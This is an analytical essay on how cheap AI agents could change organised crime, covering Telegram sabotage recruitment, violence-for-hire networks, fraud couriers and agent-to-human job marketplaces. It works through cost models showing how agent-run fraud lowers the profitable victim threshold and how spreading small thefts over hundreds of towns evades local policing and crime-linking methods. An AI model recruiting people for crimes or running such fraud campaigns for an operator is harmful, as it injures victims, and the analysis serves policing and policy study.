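OCCRP's *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’* (2024) describes how, in July 2024, journalists posed as Valeri Ivanov, an invented part-time land surveyor in Estonia who needed money, and answered an advertisement on a pro-Russian Telegram channel with 550,000 subscribers. The advertisement had appeared there at least eight times in a year. The account behind it had "bot" in its name, but a real person seemed to write most of the messages. The recruiter asked for proof of identity and accepted a fake scan. He asked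 about military service and offered $10,000 or more for each mission. He was disappointed that Ivanov worked alone and wrote, "You can do more with a group." When Ivanov asked for a specific target, the recruiter told him to suggest one.

Nobody has tied the account to a particular attack, but officials from four security agencies said the exchange closely resembled cases they had seen.

An AI agent could do most of this recruiter's job. It could hold hundreds of such conversations at once, in any language, and keep writing to people who never reply. Indrek Kannik, who directs an Estonian security think tank, calls this kind of recruitment "trash fishing" because it rarely works but costs very little. Agents would make it even cheaper, but they would be no better than the man on Telegram at telling a land surveyor from a team of reporters.

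Any stranger an operator approaches might report it. Suppose, using invented rates, that one person in 20 says yes and one in 1,000 goes to the police. An operator who wants 50 recruits would then have to approach 1,000 people, and the chance that at least one of them goes to the police would be 63%. In 2025 Poland's security service opened a Telegram chatbot in four languages to receive reports of such approaches.

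After a report of this kind, the operator may lose an account and a few days' work, but he probably won't go to prison, because the person reporting has never met him. One German security source told OCCRP that low-level recruits often don't know whether they are working for organised crime or a secret service. This ignorance is the main reason to use strangers. In the earlier arithmetic, a crew of 50 was as safe as a crew of five only if each member was a tenth as likely to expose the operator. Strangers might meet that condition because they know very little, even if none of them is loyal.

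Recruits vary in how much they know, though. More than half of the 131 perpetrators in the first ICCT and GLOBSEC study knew exactly whom they were working for. If police learn from a recruit that the client is Russia, they know which intelligence service to ask about, even without a handler's name.

### Poland's warning

In 2023, Russia's intelligence services relied mainly on "one-off agents" recruited online as needed, according to *2024–2025 Selected activities*, which Poland's Internal Security Agency (ABW) published on May 6, 2026. Over the next two years, the agency reported, they put more effort into complex cells built on close-knit organised crime networks. They preferred people with experience in armed forces, such as former soldiers and Wagner Group mercenaries, and increased training inside Russia, including with weapons and explosives.

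The agency had many cases to judge from, having opened 69 espionage investigations in 2024 and 2025, as many as from 1991 to 2023. However, these include work for Belarus and China as well as Russia. The agency's description of the shift also doesn't say how many cases involved each kind of recruit, or why Russia changed course.

The obvious explanation is that cheap recruits were not good enough. Richard Moore, then head of Britain's foreign intelligence service MI6, said in September 2024 that the criminals Russia hired were unreliable and not very professional, and that "usually we are able to roll them up pretty effectively". If ABW is right, Russia responded by hiring more criminals, but this time from gangs, whose members have already worked together and have reasons to fear or protect one another. Russia seems to have gone back to paying for trust, which recruiting on Telegram does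 not provide.

Russia may also have wanted more difficult attacks. ABW reports that the services accepted that people would die, especially in plots that could have caused air or rail disasters. Someone hired for a few hundred euros might still be adequate for graffiti. Ciesnik (2026), writing for France 24, reports a researcher's view that the amateurs laid the groundwork for more complex operations, in which case they did what Russia needed at the time.

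ICCT's figures don't settle whether the campaign is more professional. The 95% of people in its data who had no formal tie to Russian intelligence could include career gangsters.

The attack on a Polish railway in November 2025 looks like the new model of professional sabotage cells. Three Ukrainians entered Poland to carry it out, blew up a stretch of track and went straight back to Belarus. One of them reportedly had long-standing links to Russian intelligence and had taken part in an earlier, failed attack on a factory in Ukraine. One train narrowly missed the damaged section, and nobody was hurt, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Poland warns Russia is moving from low-cost recruits to professional sabotage cells*.

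A private operator with AI agents could not copy much of this. He has no training grounds and no friendly border to send people back across. He also can't take people off a state's wanted lists. ICCT describes several people Russia had convicted or was looking for who disappeared from its wanted lists and then turned up in Europe as saboteurs. He can pay people, which has been enough to get dozens of fires and acts of vandalism carried out, but Russia apparently did not think money was enough for harder jobs.

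Failure also mattered less to Russia than it would to a thief. A spokeswoman for Estonia's security service told OCCRP that such attacks are meant to spread fear, and that the amount of property destroyed does not measure their success. A fire that goes out after five minutes may still make the news, while a thief gets nothing if the courier never arrives.

### Teenagers hired to kill

Gangs in Europe now hire people for shootings and bombings in much the same way. Europol calls this "violence as a service", and in April 2025 it set up a task force called GRIMM with police from 11 countries. The task force made 280 arrests in its first year and identified more than 1,400 people linked to such crimes, according to the Associated Press' *Europol task force nets 280 arrests* (2026). By June it had also found more than 15,000 online accounts, according to ABC News' *Children are being recruited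 as criminals at an 'industrial scale'* (2026). The same article reports that gangs approach children as young as 13 on gaming sites and messaging apps.

Children are cheap to hire and easy to reach, and Swedish law gives gangs another reason to use them. Sweden can't prosecute anyone under 15, according to *Europol GRIMM taskforce nets 280 arrests* (Blackburn, 2026). Prosecutors therefore can't offer these children a shorter sentence in exchange for the recruiter's name.

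These recruits do kill people, sometimes apparently at random. In March 2025 a hired teenager shot dead a 16-year-old from Stockholm as he left a gym with friends. Detectives told the boy's mother that he had been in the wrong place at the wrong time.

Europol divides violence-for-hire into four roles, according to Security Management's *Violence-as-a-Service Providers Increasingly Recruit Minors to Carry Out Harmful Acts*. An instigator orders the violence, a recruiter finds someone to do it, enablers provide support and a perpetrator carries it out. This separation protects the people at the top. The breakdown of the first 193 arrests by Europol's task force, reported in Fudzilla's *Europol taskforce crushes online violence-for-hire gangs across Europe* (2025), fits that account.

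| Role | Arrests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 84 | 44% |
| Perpetrators | 63 | 33% |
| Enablers | 40 | 21% |
| Instigators | 6 | 3% |

Recruiters made up the largest group. If AI agents took over the recruiting, instigators would use fewer human go-betweens whom the police could arrest and question. But the 40 enablers show that a boy with a phone still needs other people's help to do the job. Europol's cases include a Dutchman accused of driving the getaway car for two minors suspected of a series of explosions in Germany.

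Some recruiters also do things that no AI agent can. In August 2026 Spanish police arrested a 21-year-old Swede suspected of involvement in about 20 serious violent offences. According to The Brussels Times' *Europol arrests expose 'violence-as-a-service' networks in Spain, France, Morocco* (2026), he allegedly supplied young recruits with guns and explosives and taught them how to use them. In September police arrested four more alleged organisers and recruiters who had been working from abroad, three in Morocco and one in Paris.

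### Couriers for telephone fraud

Fraudsters who work by telephone also need people to collect from victims in person. If a bank might block a transfer, they persuade the victim, often an elderly person, to withdraw cash or buy gold and give it to a courier. In January 2024 the FBI warned Americans about these couriers and reported losses of more than $55 million from May to December 2023.

Collecting a package takes no training and only one visit, and nobody else has to act at the same moment, so it is one of the easiest physical jobs to give to a stranger. Some couriers don't know what they are carrying. This can help the fraudster, because a driver who thinks the box holds documents is less tempted to keep it. But she also has no reason to hide anything from the police, and she can't protect herself from a danger she doesn't know about. In March 2024 an 81-year-old man in Ohio shot and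 killed a ride-hailing driver who had come to his house for a package. Callers had been threatening him and demanding money, and he thought she was one of them. Investigators said she had known nothing about the fraud.

### A marketplace where agents hire people

An AI agent can already post a job for a person to run an errand on RentAHuman, a site built for this purpose that opened on February 1, 2026. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* reports that the site's founder, Alex Liteplo, made it in a day and a half with the help of AI. The customer, or the customer's agent, describes the task, the place and the proof required, then chooses someone nearby. The site holds the payment until the customer approves the evidence, according to RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task*.

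*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) collects some of the early requests. One was to meet an agent's user outside a Barcelona club at exactly 19:30 with a cold Pepsi. Another was to assess the quality of a high school in Haiti.

RentAHuman attracted far more workers than jobs. Within two weeks it claimed 539,000 registered workers, but *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) counted only 303 active listings on February 20. The site's own total of 12,049 "bounties" counted places open to workers, and one task can have many. Registrations reached 776,000 by July, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), whose writer had signed up mostly out of curiosity. The site's front page now advertises more than 787,000 profiles.

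*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) is the most careful study of the jobs themselves. It covers all 981 listings that searches returned on May 31, all but one of them from RentAHuman. After screening, 779 were proper tasks, and 48.5% of those required physical action. That is about 380 physical tasks on a site with well over half a million profiles. Jobs from accounts labelled as agents or bots more often involved physical action, proof of location or repeated checks (75.0%, against 55.3% for accounts labelled as human).

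RentAHuman's front page advertises its profiles, countries and press coverage, but gives no count of completed jobs. Other evidence suggests the number is small. In *RentAHuman*, its entry with the start-up investor Y Combinator, the company claims 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly revenue after two weeks, or four cents per user. *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*, published by The Decoder, describes a *WIRED* reporter who offered himself at $5 an hour and earned nothing in two days. No agent approached him, so he applied for jobs himself. One agent offered $110 for delivering flowers and marketing material. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours and then emailed him.

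Idle workers would make hiring easier for an operator, but he couldn't tell from a profile whether its owner is still interested, lives near the target or would do anything illegal. He would also leave records with a company he doesn't control. About 37% of the tasks in YeckehZaare's sample required photographs, and 31% required proof of identity. Such checks help a customer rely on a stranger, but they would also help detectives.

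### Has an agent hired anyone for a crime?

Krook's *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* argues that a marketplace open to software makes it much easier to recruit people for the physical part of an attack. Krook expects agents to soon assemble whole teams, whose members might not know that they were taking part in a crime. (A later section covers who would then be liable.) But the argument rests on three scenarios. In one of the paper's real cases, a man broke into royal grounds with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II, after a chatbot had encouraged him. The chatbot did not hire him or give him the idea.

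ICCT and OCCRP describe human recruiters in the sabotage cases. Catherine De Bolle, who led Europol until May 2026, told ABC News that artificial intelligence had helped make the internet "heaven for criminal networks". None of these accounts documents an AI agent hiring or paying a person to commit a crime.

It may still have happened. A recruit who gets a message on Telegram can't easily tell whether a person or an agent wrote it, and the police may not know either unless they seize the operator's records.

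### What stays scarce

Agents can make up for some unreliability by hiring more people. Suppose a hired stranger does his part properly 80% of the time. An operator who sends 50 strangers on 50 separate errands can expect about 40 successes. A job that needs five people to all do their parts succeeds only 33% of the time. Hiring two spares raises that to 85%, if anyone can stand in for anyone else. Finding and briefing two more people used to take effort, but it takes an agent very little. However, each spare is one more person who could go to the police.

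Spare recruits don't help if none of them knows how to do the job. The second crew at the Lithuanian factory had travelled across Europe but could not start a fire. An agent can explain a task and answer questions at any hour, which may be enough for simple work, but it can't watch a recruit work or practise with him. Organisers who wanted better results in Poland and Sweden turned to training and experience.

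Recruits also have to live near the target or travel to it. About half of the identified saboteurs travelled to the country they attacked, which takes time and leaves ticket and border records. Notes from Poland reports that Polish prosecutors have charged a Russian man with coordinating at least 30 operatives in Poland. An agent could keep track of several times that number, but a campaign that strikes fifty towns on one night would still need people in all fifty at once.

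It is even harder to buy a stranger's silence. A friend may keep quiet out of loyalty and a gang member out of fear, but a tasker who has earned €200 from someone he has never met has little reason to feel either. The operator therefore has to rely on the tasker knowing little, which is easiest to arrange for a short, simple errand. The more skill a job takes, the more the tasker has to learn about it beforehand, and if someone trains him in person, he can describe the trainer.

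## Which crimes become common, and which stay rare?

Some crimes are rare because they require too many trusted people, and AI agents can ease that problem. Others are rare because hardly anyone wants to commit them, because they are physically hard, because the proceeds are difficult to turn into money, because few victims are suitable, or because the police usually catch whoever tries. Easier coordination does not directly remove any of these obstacles. An agent that could manage fifty burglars would still have to find fifty people willing to break into houses. As agents get cheaper, some crimes should therefore spread quickly while others stay about as rare as now.

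### When a crime pays

For crimes committed for money, a simple rule helps to tell them apart. Let s be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and v the amount the operator has in hand after a success, once cash-out is done. The costs are m, the direct cost of the attempt, such as phone lines or fuel; k, the coordination cost per attempt; and e, the expected penalty, which is roughly the chance of punishment times its severity (a later section derives it). An attempt pays, on average, when

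s·v > m + k + e.

The causes of rarity affect different parts of the rule. Physical difficulty lowers s or raises m. A shortage of suitable victims also lowers s, because more attempts target people who have nothing to steal or won't fall for the scam. Difficulty cashing out lowers v, and a high chance of capture raises e. When few people have a motive, v is close to zero for nearly everyone, and how common the crime is depends on the few exceptions. Having agents do the organising directly lowers only k.

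In this example with invented numbers, a caller pretends to be from the victim's bank. One call in a hundred succeeds (s = 1%) and each success brings in $2,000, so the average call brings in $20. The phone line costs $1 per call, and the operator works from a country where he feels safe enough to ignore punishment (e = 0). A human caller costs $40 per attempt, counting wages, training and supervision, so each call loses $21 on average. An AI agent costs $3 per attempt, so each call makes an average profit of $16. The victims, the story and the police are the same in both cases. Single attempts in the card thefts of 2026 cost close to $3.

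The smallest theft worth attempting also shrinks. At a 1% success rate, an operator with human callers needs victims who will each lose more than $4,100, while an operator with agents can profit from anyone who will lose more than $400. Carlini and colleagues made a similar argument about software in 2025. As lucavauda explains in *Failure got cheap*, they expect language models to make finding and exploiting flaws so cheap that attackers can profitably target thousands of niche programs that previously had too few users to justify the cost.

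An operator can also more easily afford a run of failures when each attempt is cheap. At s = 1%, 100 calls have about a 37% chance of bringing in nothing. Those calls cost the operator $4,100 with human callers and $400 with agents.

The saving matters much less when something else is the main obstacle to a crime. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a burglar succeeds 80% of the time, takes $1,000 when he does, spends $50 on each job and $20 on organising it, and faces an expected penalty of $1,000. He loses $270 per burglary on average. If an agent did all the organising for free, he would still lose $250.

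People do commit burglaries that look unprofitable by this calculation, because they are drunk, desperate or sure that nobody will catch them. The rule predicts the behaviour of an operator planning a thousand attempts much better than it predicts one person's decision to commit a burglary.

### Why most attacks earn little

Cormac Herley, a Microsoft researcher, used similar reasoning in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010). He wanted to explain why only a small fraction of the nearly two billion internet users seemed to come to harm each year, even though they often neglected basic precautions.

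Herley divides attacks into scalable and non-scalable, or targeted, ones. The cost of a scalable attack hardly depends on how many people it reaches, so doubling the number of spam emails adds very little to the sender's costs. A targeted attack takes work for each victim, so attacking twice as many people costs twice as much.

A spammer can reach far more people than an attacker who targets victims individually. In Herley's example, a spam campaign sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. If the campaign only broke even, an attacker who spent an hour at the minimum wage on each victim could reach 386 people for the same money. To earn as much as the spammer, she would need to make about 900,000 times as much from each person she approached. Personalising an attack raises its success rate by much less than that. In one experiment that Herley cites, 16% of people fell for a generic fraudulent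 email and 72% for a personalised one, or 4.5 times as many. A targeted attacker therefore has to find people with far more to steal than average, and everyone else mostly gets spam.

An AI agent falls between these two types. It does individual work for each victim, as a targeted attacker does, but for a few dollars each. Its costs still grow with the number of victims, so 350 million calls at $4 each would cost $1.4 billion. In the example above, agents cut the cost of a targeted attack to about a tenth but don't make it scalable, so the operator still has to choose whom to call.

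Choosing targets well is difficult, as Herley shows in a later paper, *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*. Take a fraud that only one person in 10,000 would fall for, with the same $2,000 haul. To cover their costs, human callers need about one success in 49 calls, and agents need one in 500. By Herley's formula, an operator with human callers can break even only by finding a visible feature, such as age or occupation, that is about 200 times as common among likely victims as among everyone else. With agents, the feature has to be only about 20 times as common. He gives figures showing that mammograms flag women who have breast cancer about 14.5 times as often as women who don't. Agents would therefore need a feature only a little more accurate than a mammogram, while human callers would need one far more accurate.

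This problem also explains why some fraudsters tell absurd stories. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), Herley argues that an absurd story helps the sender because it puts off everyone except the most likely victims. Without that filter, a fraudster would waste time answering sceptics who never pay. An AI agent can answer them in very little time, so the stories may become more believable as agents take over the replies.

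Dinei Florêncio and Herley similarly conclude in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) that an attacker can lose money on a method even when many people would be profitable victims. Knowing the name of somebody's dog will occasionally open a bank account, but finding the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth. If each name took $5 of a person's time, the full list would cost $5 million. If an agent could find each name for five cents, the list would cost $50,000. Whether that pays depends on how many accounts the names open and how much money the attacker can take from them.

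Getting the money out may be harder than stealing passwords. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves use money mules, who receive a reversible transfer and send the money on in a form the bank can't reverse. According to Herley, each mule can be used for one or two transfers. A gang with 100 mules who can each move $2,000 twice can take out $400,000, whether it has stolen a thousand passwords or a million. He also reports that a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million.

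These figures are old, and cryptocurrency has since loosened the limit for frauds in which victims send the money themselves. Particle's *FBI Reports Record Online Fraud in 2025* puts losses linked to cryptocurrency at about $11.4 billion, more than half of the online losses reported to the FBI that year. Cryptocurrency is less useful to a thief who has only card numbers, which may be one reason the biggest haul of 2026 has produced no known income.

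### Saturation

A profitable fraud attracts imitators, and each newcomer makes it less profitable for the rest. This saturation can reduce v, because a glut of stolen passwords lowers their price when money mules are scarce. It can also reduce s, because attackers compete for the same victims, and a person who has had three calls from a fake bank this month will probably hang up on the fourth.

Suppose victims in the first example grow wary and the success rate, s, falls from 1% to 0.2%. The average call then earns $4. This equals the cost of a call made by an agent, so an operator using agents breaks even, while one using human callers loses $37 a call. The result would be the same if the success rate stayed at 1% but the haul fell to $400.

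At that point operators make no profit and newcomers have no reason to join, but the calls still harm people. A million calls at a 0.2% success rate produce 2,000 victims and $4 million in losses, and the other 998,000 people get a call from a criminal.

The increase in victims by the time the profit disappears depends on how fast people become wary, which is hard to measure. If doubling the number of calls halves the success rate, the rate falls to the break-even level of 0.2% after a fivefold increase in calls, and the number of victims is the same as at the start. If halving the rate takes four times as many calls, calls can grow 25-fold before the profit disappears, and there will be five times as many victims.

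Phishing, which tricks people into giving up passwords or other details, is an older mass fraud that shows signs of saturation. According to SOCRadar, complaints about phishing and related impersonation to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) fell from 298,878 in 2023 to 193,407 in 2024 and 191,561 in 2025, though they were still the most common type. Perhaps fewer people were tricked, but people may also have stopped reporting it.

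Tailored fraud may saturate more slowly. Herley points out that a scalable attack is highly visible, because anything that reaches millions of people alerts defenders and rivals. When an agent tells each victim a different story, people learn less from what happened to their neighbours. An agent can also switch to a new story with almost no effort once the old one stops working. But people may grow suspicious of unexpected calls, whatever the story.

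Defenders can speed this up by making each attempt more expensive. Herley mentions proposals to charge a tiny sum per email, which ordinary senders would hardly notice but spammers could not afford. In the telephone example, an extra $16 per call would eliminate the agent's profit even at a 1% success rate. But a one-time expense of $16,000 would add only 16 cents per call to a campaign of 100,000 calls.

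### Ten crimes compared

The table sorts ten crimes by what has kept them rare. "Recorded" means that figures or police reports from 2025 or 2026 show whether the crime is rising or falling, although none isolates the effect of AI agents. The other placements are inferences from the rule.

| Crime | What has kept it rare | Likely effect of cheap coordination | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored impersonation fraud | Coordination cost | Much more common | Recorded rise |
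| Small extortion | Coordination cost, few suitable victims | More common | Recorded rise |
| Fake-kidnap calls | Coordination cost, few suitable victims | More common, then saturation | Inference |
| False refund, insurance and benefit claims | Coordination cost, likely capture | More common until payers tighten checks | Inference |
| Coordinated harassment | Coordination cost, lack of motive | More common | Inference |
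| Hoax emergency calls | Lack of motive, likely capture | More calls per offender | Inference |
| Cargo theft | Physical difficulty, hard cash-out | Better-chosen loads, not necessarily more thefts | Recorded fall in thefts, rise in losses |
| Burglary | Physical difficulty, likely capture | Little change | Inference |
| Arson | Lack of motive, likely capture | Little change unless a client pays | Inference |
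| Contract killing | Lack of motive, likely capture | Little change, with low confidence | Inference |

#### Fraud and extortion by conversation

Tailored impersonation is at the top of the table because most of its cost is labour. Someone has to research the victim, invent a suitable story and keep it going. Complaints to the FBI about fraudsters posing as government officials nearly doubled in 2025, according to Particle, and IC3 puts the year's losses from this fraud at $797.9 million. Email fraud against businesses, in which the thief often poses as a manager or supplier, cost another $3 billion.

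Criminals can save money by automating only part of a call. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) reports that fraud centres increasingly use voice bots to screen victims before a human takes over. In the illustrative example, suppose a bot makes every call for $4 and passes one in ten to a person, who costs $40 per call. The average attempt then costs $8, and at a 1% success rate its expected profit is $12, three-quarters of the $16 from a fully automated call. Europol still describes agents that plan and carry out crimes on their own as a developing threat, though it expects them to raise the danger from online fraud to "unprecedented levels".

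Only a small part of the recorded rise in losses can be attributed to AI so far. The FBI's report for 2025 was the first to count complaints that mention AI, and found 22,364 out of 1,008,597, or about 2%, according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*. Total losses rose 26% to $20.877 billion, an increase of about $4.3 billion. Even if all $893 million in AI-related losses were new, they would account for only about a fifth of the increase. The true share is probably higher, since a victim who was completely fooled by a cloned voice has no reason to mention AI. But the category covers any use of AI, including fake videos in investment advertisements, so it is weak evidence about agents.

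In a fake-kidnap call, the caller claims to be holding a relative who is actually safe. The caller needs to know who the relative is and, ideally, what they sound like, and agents make both easier to learn. AARP, an American organisation for older people, reports that the FBI's AI total includes "family in distress" calls with cloned voices, but gives no separate count. The trick fails if the victim reaches the relative. Once families expect such calls, they can agree on a password, so this crime could reach saturation fairly quickly.

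Extortion is already common. The FBI received 89,129 extortion complaints in 2025, more than for any crime except phishing, according to Security Point Break's *Fraud, Not Hacking, Drove 2025 Cyber Losses* (2026). Europol reports that sexual extortion cases continue to rise sharply. An extortionist has to keep up the pressure on each victim, often for days, so small demands used not to be worth the time. Agents reduce that work, but the extortionist still needs something to threaten the victim with, or a victim who believes he has it, and not everyone has a secret he can use.

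#### False claims

Criminals can collect the money from refund, insurance and benefit fraud unusually easily, because the shop, insurer or government office sends it to them. Each claim needs paperwork and a plausible account of what went wrong. Agents can produce the paperwork for thousands of small claims, but whoever runs them still needs names and bank accounts that will pass the payer's checks.

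As false claims become more common, they will probably stop working sooner than telephone fraud does. A family hears about only one or two fake kidnappings, whereas an insurer sees every claim it receives and can tighten its rules for all of them at once. The likely result is a burst of false claims against the institutions slowest to adjust, followed by more checks on honest customers.

#### Harassment and hoax emergency calls

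People who harass others usually want something other than money, so v in the rule stands for whatever the result is worth to them. Herley similarly notes that a hacker who only wants to embarrass someone can stop after getting into the account, because he doesn't need to turn access into cash. A crowded market also won't discourage someone with a grudge against a former partner, because his interest doesn't depend on how many other people have grudges.

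Coordinated harassment used to need a crowd, and most people with a grudge could not gather one. An agent can write in many voices for as long as the offender pays, so one person may be able to do what once took fifty. Lack of motive still limits the number of offenders, but each can do much more damage.

A hoax emergency call is a false report of violence or a bomb, made to send armed police to a place. It has never needed much organisation, since one person with a telephone can make one. It stayed uncommon because few people want to do it and those who do risk prison. Cheap coordination probably adds few new offenders, but it lets each of them target many places at once, so a handful of people could cause a large rise in calls. (The next section covers recorded cases.)

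#### Cargo theft

In much cargo theft today, thieves break into a freight company's email or pose as a legitimate carrier, then send a driver to collect the load. AI agents are good at desk work, so these thefts might become more common.

So far, cargo thieves have been taking more per theft rather than stealing more often. Verisk's *Cargo theft losses surge to estimated $725 million in 2025* (2026) counts 3,594 incidents in the United States and Canada in 2025, almost the same as the year before, but losses rose 60%. In the first nine months of 2026, reported thefts fell 25% (Claims Journal, *Verisk: Cargo Theft Losses Rise Despite Drop in Reported Incidents*, 2026), while the average value of a documented theft rose about 72% to $448,456 (FleetOwner, *Verisk CargoNet reports higher cargo theft losses despite fewer incidents*, 2026).

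Verisk's *Cargo theft losses more than double to $304 million in Q2* (2026) reports that incidents classified as ordinary theft fell from 488 to 378 compared with the second quarter of the previous year, while false pickups, which depend on impersonation, fell only from 165 to 158. A few multimillion-dollar thefts accounted for much of the rise in losses. Keith Lewis, a vice president at Verisk's cargo theft unit, said that the groups behind the largest losses "are trying to identify the right shipment". Computer equipment is a favourite target because it can be worth millions and still travel as ordinary freight. IBTimes UK's *Organised Thieves Steal Over $100M in AI Data Centre Equipment* (2026) reports that thieves have taken more than $100 million in data centre equipment since June.

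The rule can explain this if trucks and buyers are scarce. Each theft needs a vehicle, a driver, somewhere to put the goods and a buyer. If a gang can manage only ten pickups a month, finding a thousand possible loads helps it only by letting it choose the ten best. Making information easier to get then raises v, while the number of thefts stays the same or even falls. Agents would have this effect, but so would rising prices for copper and servers, and Verisk does not attribute the change to AI.

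#### Burglary, arson and contract killing

Agents could help burglars choose houses, but someone still has to break in and carry things out, and used televisions sell for little. Attacks on cash machines in Switzerland show how much physical obstacles can matter. There were 24 in 2025, half as many as the year before and the fewest since 2019, according to the Office of the Attorney General of Switzerland. Only about 30% succeeded, which the office attributes to better security by banks and machine operators. In terms of the rule, s had fallen, and easier coordination would not have helped attackers open the machines.

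Arson is different because it can be easy to do. Some of the saboteurs Russia hired in Europe would set a fire for a few hundred euros. But Russia had an unusual reason to want fires in many countries, and few private operators have such a reason. An owner who wants to burn a failing warehouse for the insurance money needs only one fire, and he probably already knows when the building is empty.

Contract killing is the hardest of the ten crimes to predict. Few people want someone dead badly enough to risk decades in prison, and agents don't change that. But those few face a coordination problem, because they have to find a willing killer without meeting an undercover police officer. Gangs that hire teenagers online have already made this easier. If agents made it easier still, the increase could mean many more deaths even if it were tiny as a share of all crime.

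### Small sums in many towns

In most of the crimes that agents make easier, a single operator can harm many people in many places at once, and each harm can be small. Suppose a campaign takes $400 from each of 5,000 people spread evenly over 500 towns. It makes $2 million before costs, but each town's police receive at most ten reports, worth $4,000 in total. With human callers, the operator in the earlier example needed more than $4,100 from a single victim to break even. Labour costs used to push fraudsters towards thefts big enough to interest a detective, and agents remove much of that pressure.

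Local police are badly placed to respond. Axios' *AI is reinventing crime and cops aren't ready* notes that their training and funding prepare them to chase one case at a time. A detective who spends a week on a $400 theft, with a suspect who is probably abroad, has a week less for local burglaries and assaults. Each of the 500 forces therefore has good reason to leave the case alone, so the operator's expected penalty stays close to zero.

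National figures do not yet show a shift to small thefts. The average loss per complaint to the FBI in 2025 was about $20,700, and for investment fraud it was nearly $119,000. But very large losses pull these averages up, and people who lose $400 often don't report it, so much of such a shift could be hidden in the figures.

Human groups already make large sums this way. Black Axe, a criminal organisation with roots in Nigeria, takes in billions of euros a year through "many small-scale operations that collectively have a significant impact", according to Europol's *34 arrests in Spain during action against the Black Axe criminal organisation*. Europol does not explain how it reached that estimate. The group's crimes include online fraud, drug trafficking and armed robbery. Europol says they are hard to investigate partly because the cases are small and dispersed, and because the crimes blur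 into "ordinary" local offences.

In the Spanish case, police arrested 34 people, 28 of them in Seville, over frauds that had caused more than €5.93 million in losses. They froze €119,352 in bank accounts and found €66,403 in cash, together about 3% of the losses.

Black Axe has some 30,000 registered members, which seems to contradict Reuter's argument that illegal firms stay small. But it divides its territory into around 95 zones, each with about 200 members, so it may work more like a federation of modest firms. It also works hard to ensure that it can trust members to do their part and keep quiet, using what Europol describes as strict codes of conduct and violent initiation rituals. An operator with AI agents would have far fewer members to discipline. He would still need mules to put their own names on the bank accounts. The Spanish group recruited its mules in poor areas with high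 unemployment.

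## How do police notice that scattered crimes belong together?

In the last section's example, a campaign that took $400 from each of 5,000 people left each of 500 police forces with ten small thefts at most. Police can't investigate such a campaign until someone notices that the thefts are connected. To link crimes, they can map the places where crimes pile up, look for burglaries that follow closely on one another, estimate where an offender lives from the locations of his crimes, and compare how offenders carried out their crimes. Most of these methods are geographic, and they work because a typical offender travels from home to commit crimes and returns to places he knows. But an operator whose AI agents phone people in 500 towns doesn't travel to any of them.

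### Maps of where crime piles up

A hot-spot map marks every recorded crime so that police can send patrols to the places with the most. This makes sense because crime is concentrated in very few places. In *The Law of Crime Concentration and the Criminology of Place*, Weisburd counted crimes on each street segment (both sides of a street between two intersections) in seven American cities and Tel Aviv-Yafo, Israel. Half of the crime happened on 4.2% to 6% of the segments in the five larger cities, and on 2.1% to 3.5% in the three smaller ones.

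Cincinnati police recorded about 34,000 crimes on the city's 13,550 street segments in 2009. The worst 6% of segments, about 810, had half the crimes, or roughly 21 each. The rest averaged 1.3.

Crime stays about equally concentrated even when the amount of crime changes. In Seattle, recorded crime fell by 28,545 incidents between 1989 and 2004, but throughout that period 4.6% to 5.8% of street segments accounted for half of the crime. Weisburd calls this the law of crime concentration. He used the cities he could get data for, so the range may be wider elsewhere.

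A map of last year's crimes helps police this year only if the cause of a street's crime, such as a rowdy bar, is still there. A campaign that strikes each town once doesn't concentrate crime on any street. A victim in Cincinnati would have added one dot to the map's 34,000, probably on a street that looked like thousands of others. In a telephone fraud, even that dot would be of little use, because it would show only where the victim answered the call.

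### Burglaries that follow one another

After a burglary, the risk to nearby homes rises for a while, which criminologists call a near-repeat pattern. *Space–Time Patterns of Risk* (Johnson, Bernasco and colleagues, 2007) looked for this pattern in ten areas in Australia, Britain, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United States, using a test that an epidemiologist devised in 1964 to find out whether childhood leukaemia was contagious.

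The test compares every burglary with every other one and records how far apart the two were in metres and in days. The Wirral, in north-west England, had 2,545 burglaries in a year, which makes more than three million pairs. In 366 of those pairs, the burglaries were within 100 metres and two weeks of each other. Some pairs would be that close by chance, so the researchers kept the places fixed, shuffled the dates among the burglaries and counted again, repeating this 999 times. The typical shuffle produced 296 close pairs, and none produced more than 366. The Wirral therefore had about 24% more close pairs than expected by chance, and chance alone would produce a result that extreme about one time in 1,000.

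In all ten areas, homes within 200 metres of a burgled house were at higher risk for at least two weeks, but the distance and duration varied a good deal. In Canberra the higher risk extended 1,200 metres and lasted four weeks, while in Philadelphia it extended only 200 metres but lasted eight weeks.

The researchers tested 260 combinations of distance and time in each area, and about 13 of those could look significant by chance. But they had predicted that the effect would be strongest at the shortest distance and time, and this was true in every area.

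Johnson and colleagues think this happens because the same burglar soon returns to a street he has got to know. Police data can't confirm this directly, because police don't identify the burglar in most burglaries. But the researchers cite an interview study in which 76% of burglars had returned to houses they had already burgled.

The test detects crimes that are close in both time and place. A campaign that hits 1,000 towns once each produces 499,500 pairs of crimes, but none within 200 metres, so the test would find nothing even if all the crimes happened on one night.

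### Working back to the offender's home

The further a place is from an offender's home, the less likely he is to commit a crime there. *Crime location choice*, from the Dutch crime research institute NSCR, describes this pattern, known as distance decay, as a recurring finding. In England, the criminologists Paul Wiles and Andrew Costello found that offenders travelled about three kilometres to their crimes on average.

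Geographic profiling uses distance decay in reverse. Kim Rossmo, a Vancouver police officer who became a criminologist, developed the best-known version in the 1990s. A computer divides the map into small cells and gives each cell a score for how well it would explain the crimes if the offender lived there. In a simplified version, a cell at distances d₁, d₂ and so on from the n crimes gets

score = 1/d₁ + 1/d₂ + … + 1/dₙ.

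Rossmo's own formula also lowers the score of cells right next to a crime, on the theory that offenders avoid their own doorstep.

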